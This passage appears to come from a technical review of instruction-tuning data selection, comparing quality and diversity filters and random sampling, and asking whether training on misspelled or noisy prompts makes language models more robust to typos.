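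Standard benchmarks show more clearly that filtering for quality can leave a gap in a model's abilities. On DROP, which tests numerical reasoning about passages, models tuned on random, quality-only and QDIT selections from UltraChat scored 26.24, 17.01 and 26.73, respectively. Alpaca showed a similar pattern, with 26.32, 19.62 and 27.02. But for the mixture, quality-only selection raised the score from 20.33 to 26.37. Whether a quality filter removes something important seems to depend on the pool it selects from.

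Bukharin and colleagues suggest that variety helps because a varied selection is more likely to contain something close to each test prompt. One test prompt asked for help with a short video. The QDIT selection contained a request for a short video on nutrition, and the model trained on it gave useful suggestions. The nearest example in the quality-only selection was unrelated, and the model trained on that selection only repeated the requirements. They caution that it is hard to attribute the overall gains to this kind of coverage.

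More diversity was not always better. Values of α between 0.5 and 0.9 typically worked best, and performance dropped significantly at 0.1.

The word "robust" in the paper's title refers to these low-scoring answers. A hard prompt may be perfectly spelled, and the experiment did not compare prompts with degraded copies of themselves, so it does not measure robustness to messy input.

### Which kind of variety predicts better answers?

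Facility location is one of many ways to measure diversity. Yang, Nan and colleagues tested 11 of them in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025). They used various selection methods to build 53 datasets of 10,000 examples, tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each and had GPT-4 judge the chat answers. They repeated this with 25 datasets and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, then calculated the correlation between each measure and performance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

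| Measure | What makes a dataset diverse | Correlation, Llama 3 | Correlation, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | A high proportion of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Facility location | A close counterpart for everything in the pool | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Examples far from their closest neighbours | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Partition entropy | An even spread over clusters of the pool | 0.86 | 0.63 |
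| NovelSum | Examples that differ from close neighbours, with allowance for crowded topics | 0.97 | 0.90 |

NovelSum is the researchers' own measure. It adds up a novelty score for every example i in the dataset:

novelty(i) = Σ (over every other example j) of (1 / rank of j) × √density(j) × distance(i, j)

The nearest neighbour has rank 1, the next nearest rank 2 and so on, so differences from close neighbours count most. The density term increases distances in crowded regions. Two maths problems may have similar embeddings but teach different things, and a measure based on raw distance would treat them as nearly redundant.

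The correlations partly reflect extreme cases. Some datasets contained many duplicates, with only 100 unique examples in one setting, and others came entirely from Alpaca or Dolly, which differ from the main pool in more than variety. Yang and colleagues also tested NovelSum more directly by using it to choose training data for Llama 3. The combined performance score was 1.55, compared with 1.20 for random selection and 1.25 for QDIT's diversity function without a quality score. On Qwen2.5, QDIT's diversity function beat random selection by a wider margin, 1.23 to 0.87.

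Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, tested diversity by removing it from a working method. Their method scores a training example by putting it in a model's prompt and measuring how much it helps with related examples. They start from a ratio called instruction-following difficulty, based on perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text:

difficulty = perplexity(response given the instruction) / perplexity(response alone)

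An example gets a high score if including it in the prompt lowers this ratio for other examples. To account for diversity, the method groups related examples into clusters and tests a candidate on one from each, and it later skips any candidate too similar to those already selected.

Han and Huang selected 10% of two datasets and tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the selected data. They used GPT-4.1-mini to compare these models with ones tuned on the full datasets, using the same winning score as the QDIT study.

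| Dataset and model | Full method | No clustering of test examples | No similarity limit in selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, Llama 3.1 | 1.215 | 1.140 | 1.155 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Mistral | 1.261 | 1.181 | 1.198 |
| WizardLM, Llama 3.1 | 1.169 | 1.132 | 1.154 |
| WizardLM, Mistral | 1.308 | 1.204 | 1.239 |

Removing either step lowered the score in all four settings, by between 0.015 and 0.104, but every reduced version still beat training on the full dataset. In this study, variety supplemented a useful score for individual examples rather than replacing it. The similarity limit is the only part that directly makes the training set more varied, and removing it had the smaller effect each time.

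### Which kind of polish helps?

Quality scores need the same scrutiny as diversity measures. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple ones:

- the length of the whole example,
- response ratio, which is the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt,
- semantic density, which is higher when the response uses rarer words, and
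- alignment, which is how similar the prompt and response are in meaning.

For each score, they sorted the examples and split them into low, middle and high bins with roughly equal token counts. They then tuned a separate model on each bin, repeating this for two base models, Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and two collections of language tasks, Natural Instructions and FLAN. This took 48 training runs, each on a 10% sample of the data.

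Response ratio was the most reliable guide. Models trained on its high bin predicted held-out responses better than models trained on its other bins. When a language model graded the answers, the differences were much less clear and the ranges overlapped heavily.

Alignment looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle bin did best. Necula and colleagues found that this bin contained 49.2% of the FLAN examples with the highest response ratios. When they removed those examples and rebinned the rest, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the highest alignment barely changed the results for response ratio. Part of the apparent benefit of alignment therefore came from long responses.

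This is probably because, with total tokens fixed, a higher response ratio gives the model more response tokens to learn from. The study used one random seed per run and covered only early training, so small differences may not be reliable. Necula and colleagues also warn against using response ratio as a universal filter, because it undervalues short answers that are correct and useful. Such a filter would also disfavor conversations in which users paste in a long document and ask a brief question about it, which are common in real chat logs.

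### Random selection is hard to beat

Many selection methods do no better than a random sample, though any method should at least do that, since a random sample roughly preserves the mix of the pool and takes almost no work to draw. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared published methods with five random draws of 10,000 examples from large, diverse pools, and none of the methods was significantly better.

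Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They made different selections of 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks, along with scores on two that show how uneven the results could be. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge chat answers, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension.

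| Selection | Average | AlpacaEval | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 33.9 | 81.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 47.5 | 43.2 | 87.9 |
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 | 5.6 | 80.3 |
| Highest instruction-following difficulty | 35.7 | 57.4 | 17.0 |
| Human-curated mixture (Tülu 2) | 49.5 | 54.4 | 86.9 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 45.6 | 89.0 |

Selecting data by instruction-following difficulty produced the best AlpacaEval chat score of any method in the table but a very poor reading score, so the dataset would have looked excellent on AlpacaEval alone. This is the strongest evidence in these studies for the worry about filters, although this filter selects for difficulty rather than correctness or good writing.

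Drawing equally from each source raised the average for random selection by 3 points, so variety helped with little extra effort. The gain didn't carry over to a newer setup with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the Tülu 3 pool, where balanced random selection scored 74.7 and ordinary random selection scored 74.6.

RDS+ did beat random selection in both setups, scoring 76.1 in the newer one. It uses a language model's internal representations to find training examples similar to sample questions from each task, choosing examples for each task in turn. In the main runs, the sample questions came from the same tasks as the benchmarks, but Ivison and colleagues also tried questions from elsewhere. For Llama 2, prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, gave an average of 50.4, almost matching the main run's 50.9, while WildChat prompts gave 47.8, barely above balanced random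 selection. For Llama 3.1, Arena Hard prompts gave only 67.3, well below random selection. The method can work without questions from the target tasks, but its results depend on the questions and the setup.

Several later studies also found little advantage in selecting examples over sampling them at random. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers kept the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning and predicted a gain of more than 2 points over a random subset of the same size. Training on the selected examples gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random subset and 69.5 for the full set of 62,562 examples. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five ways of selecting by difficulty and found random selection consistently competitive and often best. Performance levelled off once the training set included half of the data, which suggests that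 the pools contained many redundant examples.

Mixing high-scoring examples with random ones can also help. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compared taking only the top-scoring examples with taking half from the top and half at random. The mixed selection did better in three of five instruction-tuning setups. One reason, according to the paper, is that its scores estimate the benefit of adding an example to a random pool, so they become less accurate when the final dataset is very unlike a random pool.

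There are exceptions. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA always did worse when tuned on random subsets of Alpaca than on the full dataset, but it did better on subsets chosen by the paper's own score. Han and Huang tuned Llama 3.1 on a selected 30% of a medical dataset. The model scored 46.03 on the MedQA exam questions, compared with 29.53 for a random 30% and 44.22 for the full dataset. On another medical test, the full dataset gave the higher score, 71.33 against 65.33, perhaps because it covered more facts.

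*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search over sequences of filtering, mixing and deduplication. The resulting datasets beat random selection and single filters on reasoning tasks, so selection can work, but a high score on a quality measure isn't enough to show that it has worked.

### Variety in the responses

The studies so far mostly vary which examples a model sees. Developers can also keep the prompts fixed and vary which model answers them. For *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025), Feuer and Hegde collected responses to WildChat prompts from more than 50 open models. They then tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 250,000 conversations from one of those models at a time.

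Chat scores depended heavily on which model wrote the training responses. On AlpacaEval, the tuned model scored 41.00 when trained on responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 13.44 when trained on responses from the 104-billion-parameter Command R+. Scores on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, ranged only from 0.46 to 0.49. The tuned models closely copied the formatting of the models that wrote their training responses, and Feuer and Hegde conclude that comprehensiveness, clarity and tone are easy to pass on, unlike skill at mathematics.

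Mixing response models brought no overall benefit. With 500,000 conversations, responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama gave an average score of 0.37 across nine benchmarks, compared with 0.35 for responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.36 for a blend of the two. The researchers advise choosing the best response model instead of blending several.

Feuer and Hegde also left users' prompts as they were. Their final mixture combined about 247,000 WildChat conversations, answered by Qwen2.5, with about 120,000 knowledge and algebra examples. It outperformed the Tülu 3 instruction data on average with 40% as many examples. Evidently, a model can do well on benchmarks after training on prompts in users' own spelling and phrasing, provided the responses are good. Feuer and Hegde did not train a second model on tidied versions of the same prompts, so the effect of the users' wording remains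 unknown.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found a benefit from mixing sources of synthetic data. They generated answers to the prompts in Dolly with either one Llama 3.1 model or four models from different companies, then tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on these answers. Tuning on answers from a single source tended to narrow the range of what the model wrote. Compared with those models, the ones tuned on several sources kept a wider range and were better at predicting human-written text from Dolly.

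The disagreement with Feuer and Hegde may stem from different measures, since a model can write in more varied ways without scoring higher on a benchmark. The comparison also changes more than the number of sources. The single source was always a Llama model, like the model being trained, while the mixture included other model families with their own styles and safety training. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from these differences. For the 70-billion-parameter model, mixing answers from several very large models also increased the share of fluent, harmful replies to jailbreak prompts.

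Variety within responses can also mean different ways of solving a problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that larger sets of worked maths solutions include more of the rare methods, and that models trained on these larger sets use those methods to solve more questions in other reasoning tasks.

### Variety of topics and variety of spelling

The main studies differ in what they changed, which makes it risky to add their results together.

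| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Selection by quality, by both quality and diversity, or at random | Base model and number of examples | Judged answers, reward scores and benchmarks |
| Yang and colleagues | Selection method and source of the data | Base model and 10,000 examples | Judged chat answers |
| Han and Huang | Selection score and diversity steps | Base model and 10% of the pool | Judged answers and benchmarks |
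| Necula and colleagues | Low, middle or high bin of a quality score | Base model and approximate token total | Prediction of held-out responses and judged answers |
| Ivison and colleagues | Selection method | Base model and number of examples | Seven benchmarks |
| Feuer and Hegde | Model that wrote the responses | Base model, source of prompts and number of conversations | Nine benchmarks |
| Schaffelder and Gatt | One or several models writing the responses | Dolly prompts and the model in training | Range of output, prediction of human text, safety and bias |

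None of these comparisons is between clean prompts and misspelled copies of the same prompts. They provide good evidence about the range of requests a model can handle, but very little about how badly written a request can be before the model fails.

Spelling mostly doesn't affect the diversity measures. Suppose the invented pool of letters also held a misspelled copy of prompt A, with a similarity of 0.95 to the original. Once A was selected, adding the copy would raise QDIT's diversity by only 0.05, compared with 0.9 for the bread question. Yet the copy might be the more useful example for a model that needs training on typos. An embedding model that handled typos poorly could cause the opposite error, making the copy look like a new topic.

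Counting distinct words wouldn't solve the problem, because the type-token ratio rises both with misspellings, each of which counts as a new word, and with a richer vocabulary. The weak negative correlations that Yang and colleagues found for this measure therefore don't show whether typos help or hurt. They also removed some of the variety that matters here when they prepared the data, dropping examples shorter than 256 tokens, which they considered often low in quality, and examples made up overwhelmingly of non-English text.

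*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) comes closer to testing variety of form. Models trained with one fixed instruction template performed poorly when the instructions changed, while models trained with varied prompts performed well on variants that were not in their training data. The training prompts varied in their instructions but not in errors of spelling or grammar.

Random selection has an advantage that the benchmarks don't measure. On average, it keeps misspelled, terse and mixed-language prompts in the same proportion as the pool. Selection by score does this only if the score is unrelated to how people write.

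## The view that training should contain the errors of real use

Some researchers want to keep users' misspelled prompts in the training data and also add errors to prompts on purpose, while keeping the target responses correct. Most of their arguments are older than chat assistants and come from learning theory, robotics and machine translation. Each argument depends on assumptions that may not hold for a pretrained language model.

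### Distribution shift

Learning theory usually assumes that a model meets the same mix of inputs in use as in training. Distribution shift is any departure from this. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive a limit on how much harm a shift can do to a classifier. With clean prompts as the training domain, it reads

error on real prompts ≤ error on clean prompts + d + c

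Here d is the divergence, twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any one set of inputs. The last term, c, measures how much the correct answers differ between the domains, and is zero if typos never change what the user wants.

Suppose a classifier trained on data without typos gets 5% of clean prompts wrong. In use, a tenth of prompts contain typos and the rest are just like the training data. Then d is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the error could be as high as 25%. If every prompt in use contains a typo, d is 2 and the limit is 205%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

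Even with a limit this loose, the classifier might still read every typo correctly. Ben-David and colleagues consider d too strict and replace it with a divergence that counts only how much the rate of disagreement between two candidate models changes from one kind of data to the other. If models that agree on clean prompts also agree on misspelled ones, the shift adds little error. Pretraining might have this effect by leaving instruction tuning to choose among models that all read "temprature" as "temperature". Whether it does can't be derived from the theorem, so someone has to test the model on misspelled prompts.

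The same paper supports mixing the two kinds of data. When a developer has many examples from the training domain and a few from real use, the best weighting depends on the divergence between them and the amount of each. In a sentiment classification experiment, intermediate weightings worked better than training on either source alone or weighting every example equally.

### Noise as regularization

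Regularization is any technique that discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding small random numbers to a network's inputs has this effect. If the noise averages zero and has variance η², training on noisy inputs is approximately the same as minimising

error on clean inputs + η² × average squared slope

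The slope is how fast the output changes as the input changes, so the noise favours models whose output barely changes when the input changes slightly.

For a model with one input, y = wx, the result takes one line of algebra. Let t be the target and ξ the noise. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

average of (w(x + ξ) − t)² = (wx − t)² + 2w(wx − t) × average of ξ + w² × average of ξ² = (wx − t)² + η²w²

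Here w is the slope, and the middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. Suppose there are two training examples, x = 1 with target 2 and x = −1 with target −2. Without noise, the best w is 2, which fits both exactly. If 0.5 is added to the input half the time and subtracted the other half, then η² = 0.25, the quantity to minimise becomes (w − 2)² + 0.25w², and the best w falls to 1.6. The model is now less sensitive to noise, because an input error of 0.5 moves the output by 0.8 instead of 1. But it is also less accurate on clean inputs, and when x is exactly 1 it outputs 1.6 instead of 2.

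Bishop's proof requires the noise to be small, because it approximates the network near each input by its slope and curvature. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and one wrong letter can replace a token with an unrelated one or split a word into several pieces. A typo such as "waether" for "weather" is therefore too large a change for the approximation to cover.

Noise in text can still regularize a model, but in another way. N-gram models, an older kind of language model, predict each word from counts of short word sequences. Many reasonable sequences never occur in the training text, so developers smooth the counts by blending in those for shorter sequences. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, derived a connection between this smoothing and adding noise to a neural model's input, and used it to design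 noise that improved language modelling and translation. *Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2019) explains that counts taken from noised text correspond to a mixture of n-gram models. This connection is a reason to expect better predictions after unfamiliar word sequences, but it doesn't imply that a model will learn to read misspellings.

### Compounding errors

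An agent's own actions determine what it sees next. If it trains only on flawless runs, it has no examples of the situations that follow its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound for a learner that imitates an expert:

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

T is the number of steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε is how often the learner errs in situations that the expert reaches. The T² arises because a mistake can spoil every step after it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. Over 20 steps it takes about 2 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only its own step. Over 100 steps the figures are about 37 and 1.

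Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects training data where the learner actually goes:

1. Train the learner on the expert's runs.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each one.
4. Add these examples to the data, retrain on everything and repeat.

The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. u is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when mistakes are irreversible, and the advantage then disappears.

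In a kart-racing game, a model trained only on a human expert's laps didn't improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the model trained to imitate it often got stuck when it ended up right against one.

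Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute that plain imitation is inherently this fragile. They analyse imitation with logarithmic loss, which instruction tuning also uses. When the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner uses one policy throughout, and the learner is able to match the expert exactly, the upper limit on how far the learner can fall short of the expert grows only in proportion to T. Without further assumptions, collecting corrections as in DAgger can't improve on that guarantee. But a small model copying a much larger one may be unable to match it exactly, and Foster and colleagues accept that corrections probably do help in practice.

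Errors in the training data did help in a test on coding agents. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a student model start fixing a software bug, then handed the unfinished job to an expert model at a random turn. They kept only runs whose final code passed its tests. The student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already trained on some expert runs, and the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

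| Further training data | Bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 runs by the expert alone | 36.0% |
| 2,000 runs by the expert alone and 961 handovers | 40.0% |
| The same mixture, also training on the student's own steps | 31.8% |

The second and third rows use almost the same number of runs, so the 4-point gain is reasonable evidence for including the student's mistakes. The mistakes helped as context for the expert's corrections, but the last row shows that nearly all the benefit disappeared when the student also trained to reproduce its own steps. This matches the distinction between input noise and response noise.

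Collecting corrections from people is harder. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between a robot's actions and a human's makes it difficult for the human to give useful corrections.

### Domain randomization

Robotics researchers often train in simulations that are tidier than real rooms. Domain randomization varies the simulator's settings at random during training, in the hope that reality will look like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate objects on a table using simulated images with random textures, lighting, camera positions and irrelevant objects. They tested the networks on real photographs and also tried removing one kind of variation at a time from the training images.

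| Training images | Error, object alone | Error, cluttered table |
|---|---|---|
| All variations | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm |
| No random pixel noise | 1.4 cm | 1.9 cm |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm |
| No irrelevant objects | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm |

When the object was alone on the table, the network trained without clutter had an error only 0.2 cm higher than the network trained with clutter. On a cluttered table, its error was four times as high. A test with the object alone would have missed this weakness. Adding random pixel noise to the training images made almost no difference, so the network needed practice with clutter in particular.

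Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, also found that the kind of variation matters. In more than 10,000 trials on real robots, varying table height and camera position in training helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting.

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove that domain randomization can work without any real-world training data, but they make the strong assumption that one of the simulated environments matches the real one. Their guarantee also relies on a policy with memory, which can work out from experience which environment it is in. A language model can often do something similar by working out from earlier messages how a user types.

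Widening the range of variation may not satisfy that condition. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, point out that a simulator cannot produce some real effects at any setting, such as certain kinds of friction in a robot's joints. Similarly, a program that only swaps letters will never turn "night" into "nite", however many swaps it makes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that overly broad ranges make robots cautious without fixing the failures seen in real use.

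*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same approach to language models that use tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text and mechanical errors with temporary tool errors.

### The precedent from machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested the idea on text before large language models existed. They translated TED talks into English from French, German and Czech. For natural errors, they collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, then misspelled every word for which they had an example. This changed 40% to 51% of the words in the test sets, far more than people misspell in ordinary typing. They also made synthetic errors by swapping two letters in a word, scrambling all its letters or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

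BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. On German with natural errors, the BLEU scores of three systems trained on clean text fell from 30–35 to 10–14. Spelling correction recovered only part of the loss. Google Translate scored 43.3 on clean French and 16.7 on French with natural errors, and accepting a spell checker's first suggestions raised that to 21.4. For Czech, the suggestions made the translations slightly worse.

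Belinkov and Bisk then trained one of the systems on degraded copies of the same text. This system builds its representation of each word from the word's letters. These are its BLEU scores for French.

| Training text | Clean test | Swapped letters | Scrambled words | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swapped letters | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
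| Scrambled words | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Scrambled, keyboard and natural | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on one kind of error mostly helped only with that kind. Training on scrambled words also helped with swapped letters, which are a milder form of scrambling, but training on swaps didn't help with scrambled words. None of the synthetic errors in the table improved the score on natural ones. This may be because they didn't imitate two common kinds of natural error. In a sample of about 40 natural German errors, 34% followed the sound of the word and 32% left out letters.

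Training on text with natural errors more than doubled the score on text with such errors, but lowered the score on clean text by almost 14 points. The drop might have been smaller if the clean text had been mixed with the degraded text instead of replaced by it. The gain may be overstated, because the training and test errors came from the same list of misspellings.

A later study, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), found a larger benefit from synthetic errors. It reports that training on a mixture of them recovered 20% (Czech) to 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural errors and changed scores on clean text by less than a point. On German text with as many natural errors as possible, the BLEU score rose from 12.49 to 23.34. But the same training had no significant effect on MTNT, a test set of Reddit comments, so gains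 on text packed with misspellings may not carry over to what people post online.

All these experiments kept the target translations correct. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah, 2018) instead doubled a training set by adding text crawled from the web, where the translations can be wrong. The neural system's score fell by 9.9 BLEU points.

### When the theory predicts no benefit

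Adding errors to training data can do little if pretraining has already taught the model to handle them. A model that scores 80 on clean prompts and 79 on misspelled ones has only one point to recover. The translation systems in Belinkov and Bisk's study had far more to gain than the later, more robust ones that Peters and Martins tested.

Errors in training prompts can do harm when they change or obscure what the prompt asks. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, showed that noisy inputs in effect train a network towards a blurred version of the true target. Suppose a dataset asks for definitions of "bat" and "bet" equally often, and random typos turn 10% of each into the other while the answers stay the same. One in ten prompts that ask for a definition of "bet" then comes with the definition of "bat". A developer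 could drop such examples or, where the prompt has become ambiguous, change the answer so that the model asks what the user meant.

Training on the wrong errors can also teach a model to ignore information that matters. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns of this with implausible combinations of simulator settings. In text, randomly changing capital letters might help with users who type in lowercase, but it could also teach a model to treat "Polish" and "polish" as the same word. If real users rarely make the errors in the training data, the model could lose such distinctions without getting much better at handling real input.

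## Does instruction tuning make models less tolerant of typos?

If clean post-training data makes models worse at reading messy prompts, typos might hurt a tuned model's performance more than its base model's. Two studies from 2025 compared base and tuned models, and their results seem to conflict. In one, instruction tuning did not make models more robust to typos and may have made them less robust. In the other, models learned to cope with strangely encoded prompts during instruction tuning, although the training data contained none.

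### How MulTypo makes typos

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, introduced MulTypo, a program that imitates slips on a physical keyboard. It multiplies a chosen typo rate by the number of words to get the number of typos, so at 10% a 50-word question gets five. For each typo, the program

1. picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so that a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely as a four-letter one,
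2. picks a position in the word, never the first letter and more often a late one than an early one, and
3. replaces the letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, deletes it or swaps it with the next letter (28.25% each), or adds a neighbouring letter after it (15.25%).

The program swaps two letters only if a trained typist would use different hands for them, because such slips occur when the hands get out of sync. It also leaves numbers alone, whether written as digits or words, so typos can't change the sums in a maths question.

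At least 15 people in each of seven languages judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half came from MulTypo and half from a simpler program that made the same four kinds of error without accounting for keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.00 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.79 of the other 15. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

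The sentences had typo rates of 10%, 40% or 70%, and people found them less natural as the rate rose. Even 10% is more than four times the estimated rate in the English Reddit posts that Peters and Martins used.

The simpler program's typos lowered a tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's scores on maths and reading comprehension significantly more than MulTypo's did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's pretraining data already contained typos like MulTypo's.

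### Which tasks and models lose most

The main experiment tested nine base models and the tuned version of each. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families and had between 1 and 13 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt included three solved examples. The typos appeared in the test questions and the example questions, but not in the task instructions or the example answers.

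These are approximate results for tuned models, averaged over languages, which differed in how much they suffered.

| Task | Models | Typo rate | Clean score | Score with typos | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Qwen | 10% | 50 | 45 | 10% |
| Maths | Gemma | 40% | 48 | 33 | 31% |
| Maths | Qwen | 70% | 40 | 27 | 33% |

Typos had much less effect on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen's score barely changed at a 10% typo rate, and OLMo lost less than 10 points even at 70%. Part of this apparent robustness may come from guessing, which gets about a third of the answers right. Maths problems give a model more chances to fail, because misreading one relationship can make every later step wrong.

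Larger models seemed more robust, but this depends on whether the drop in score is measured in relative terms or in points. For each size of tuned model, Liu and colleagues give the average score at a 10% typo rate, N, and the relative drop, r. The clean score is therefore N / (1 − r). For the smallest Gemma model, it is 21.46 / 0.901 = 23.8, so typos lower the score by 2.4 points. The table gives both measures for every size.

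| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

The largest Gemma and OLMo models lost about as many points as the smallest ones, but a smaller share of their scores, because they started from much higher clean scores. The largest Qwen model lost more points than the smallest, but the same share of its score.

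### Base models against tuned models

Liu and colleagues warn in their abstract that instruction tuning may make models more brittle, but in their results section they conclude only that tuned models remain equally brittle. The second claim fits the evidence better. They report that tuned models often lost at least as many points as base models at typo rates of 10% and 40%, but they don't show that this happened consistently.

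Measuring the drop in points, rather than as a percentage of the clean score, also makes tuned models look worse. The tuned Gemma models lost 15 of 48 points on maths, or 31%. The paper plots the base models' scores on a graph but doesn't give the numbers, so their percentage drop can't be calculated. But if a base model had a clean score of 35 and also lost 15 points, its drop would be 43%, and the tuned model would look more robust by that measure.

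In general, a tuned model loses a larger share of its score only if

tuned model's loss / base model's loss > tuned model's clean score / base model's clean score

With clean scores of 48 for the tuned model and 35 for the base model, the tuned model would have to lose over 37% more points to lose a larger share of its score. Tuning generally raised clean scores in this study, so when both versions lost the same number of points, the tuned one usually lost a smaller share. Very weak base models distort the comparison further, since a model that scores 10 can't lose 15 points.

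*LANTERN* (2026) reports the opposite result for open-ended questions. Tuned models were more resilient than base models, and base models in the Llama family varied widely. Some of its evidence is that tuned models scored higher on the altered questions, which doesn't by itself show that their scores dropped less.

A third study suggests that models differ little in how they respond to errors. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured how far errors in a text shifted a model's probabilities for the next token. It tested 18 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including both base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B. The choice of model explained only 4.6% of the variation in the shift when some characters were replaced with random ones, and 0.7% when words were missing. Tuning is one of the differences between models, so it can't explain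 more of the variation than that. It therefore had little effect on this measure. But the size of the shift doesn't determine whether the model's final answer changes.

### What a typo does to tokens

A model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer produces these tokens, usually by byte-pair encoding. This method builds its vocabulary by starting with single bytes (one per English letter), merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeating this many times. It then applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so a given word always gets the same tokens.

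A typo can completely change how a word is split into tokens. In an example from Tsuji and colleagues, "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", neither of which has to do with age. Tao and colleagues found that replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, depending on the tokenizer, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

They also tested whether the new split causes some of the damage. They trained four models in the same way to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. One took single characters as input, and the other three took ordinary tokens. With 10% of characters replaced, the character-based model kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the others kept between 49% and 55%. These were small encoder models, which represent text instead of generating it, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chat assistants.

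### Correct text in unfamiliar tokens

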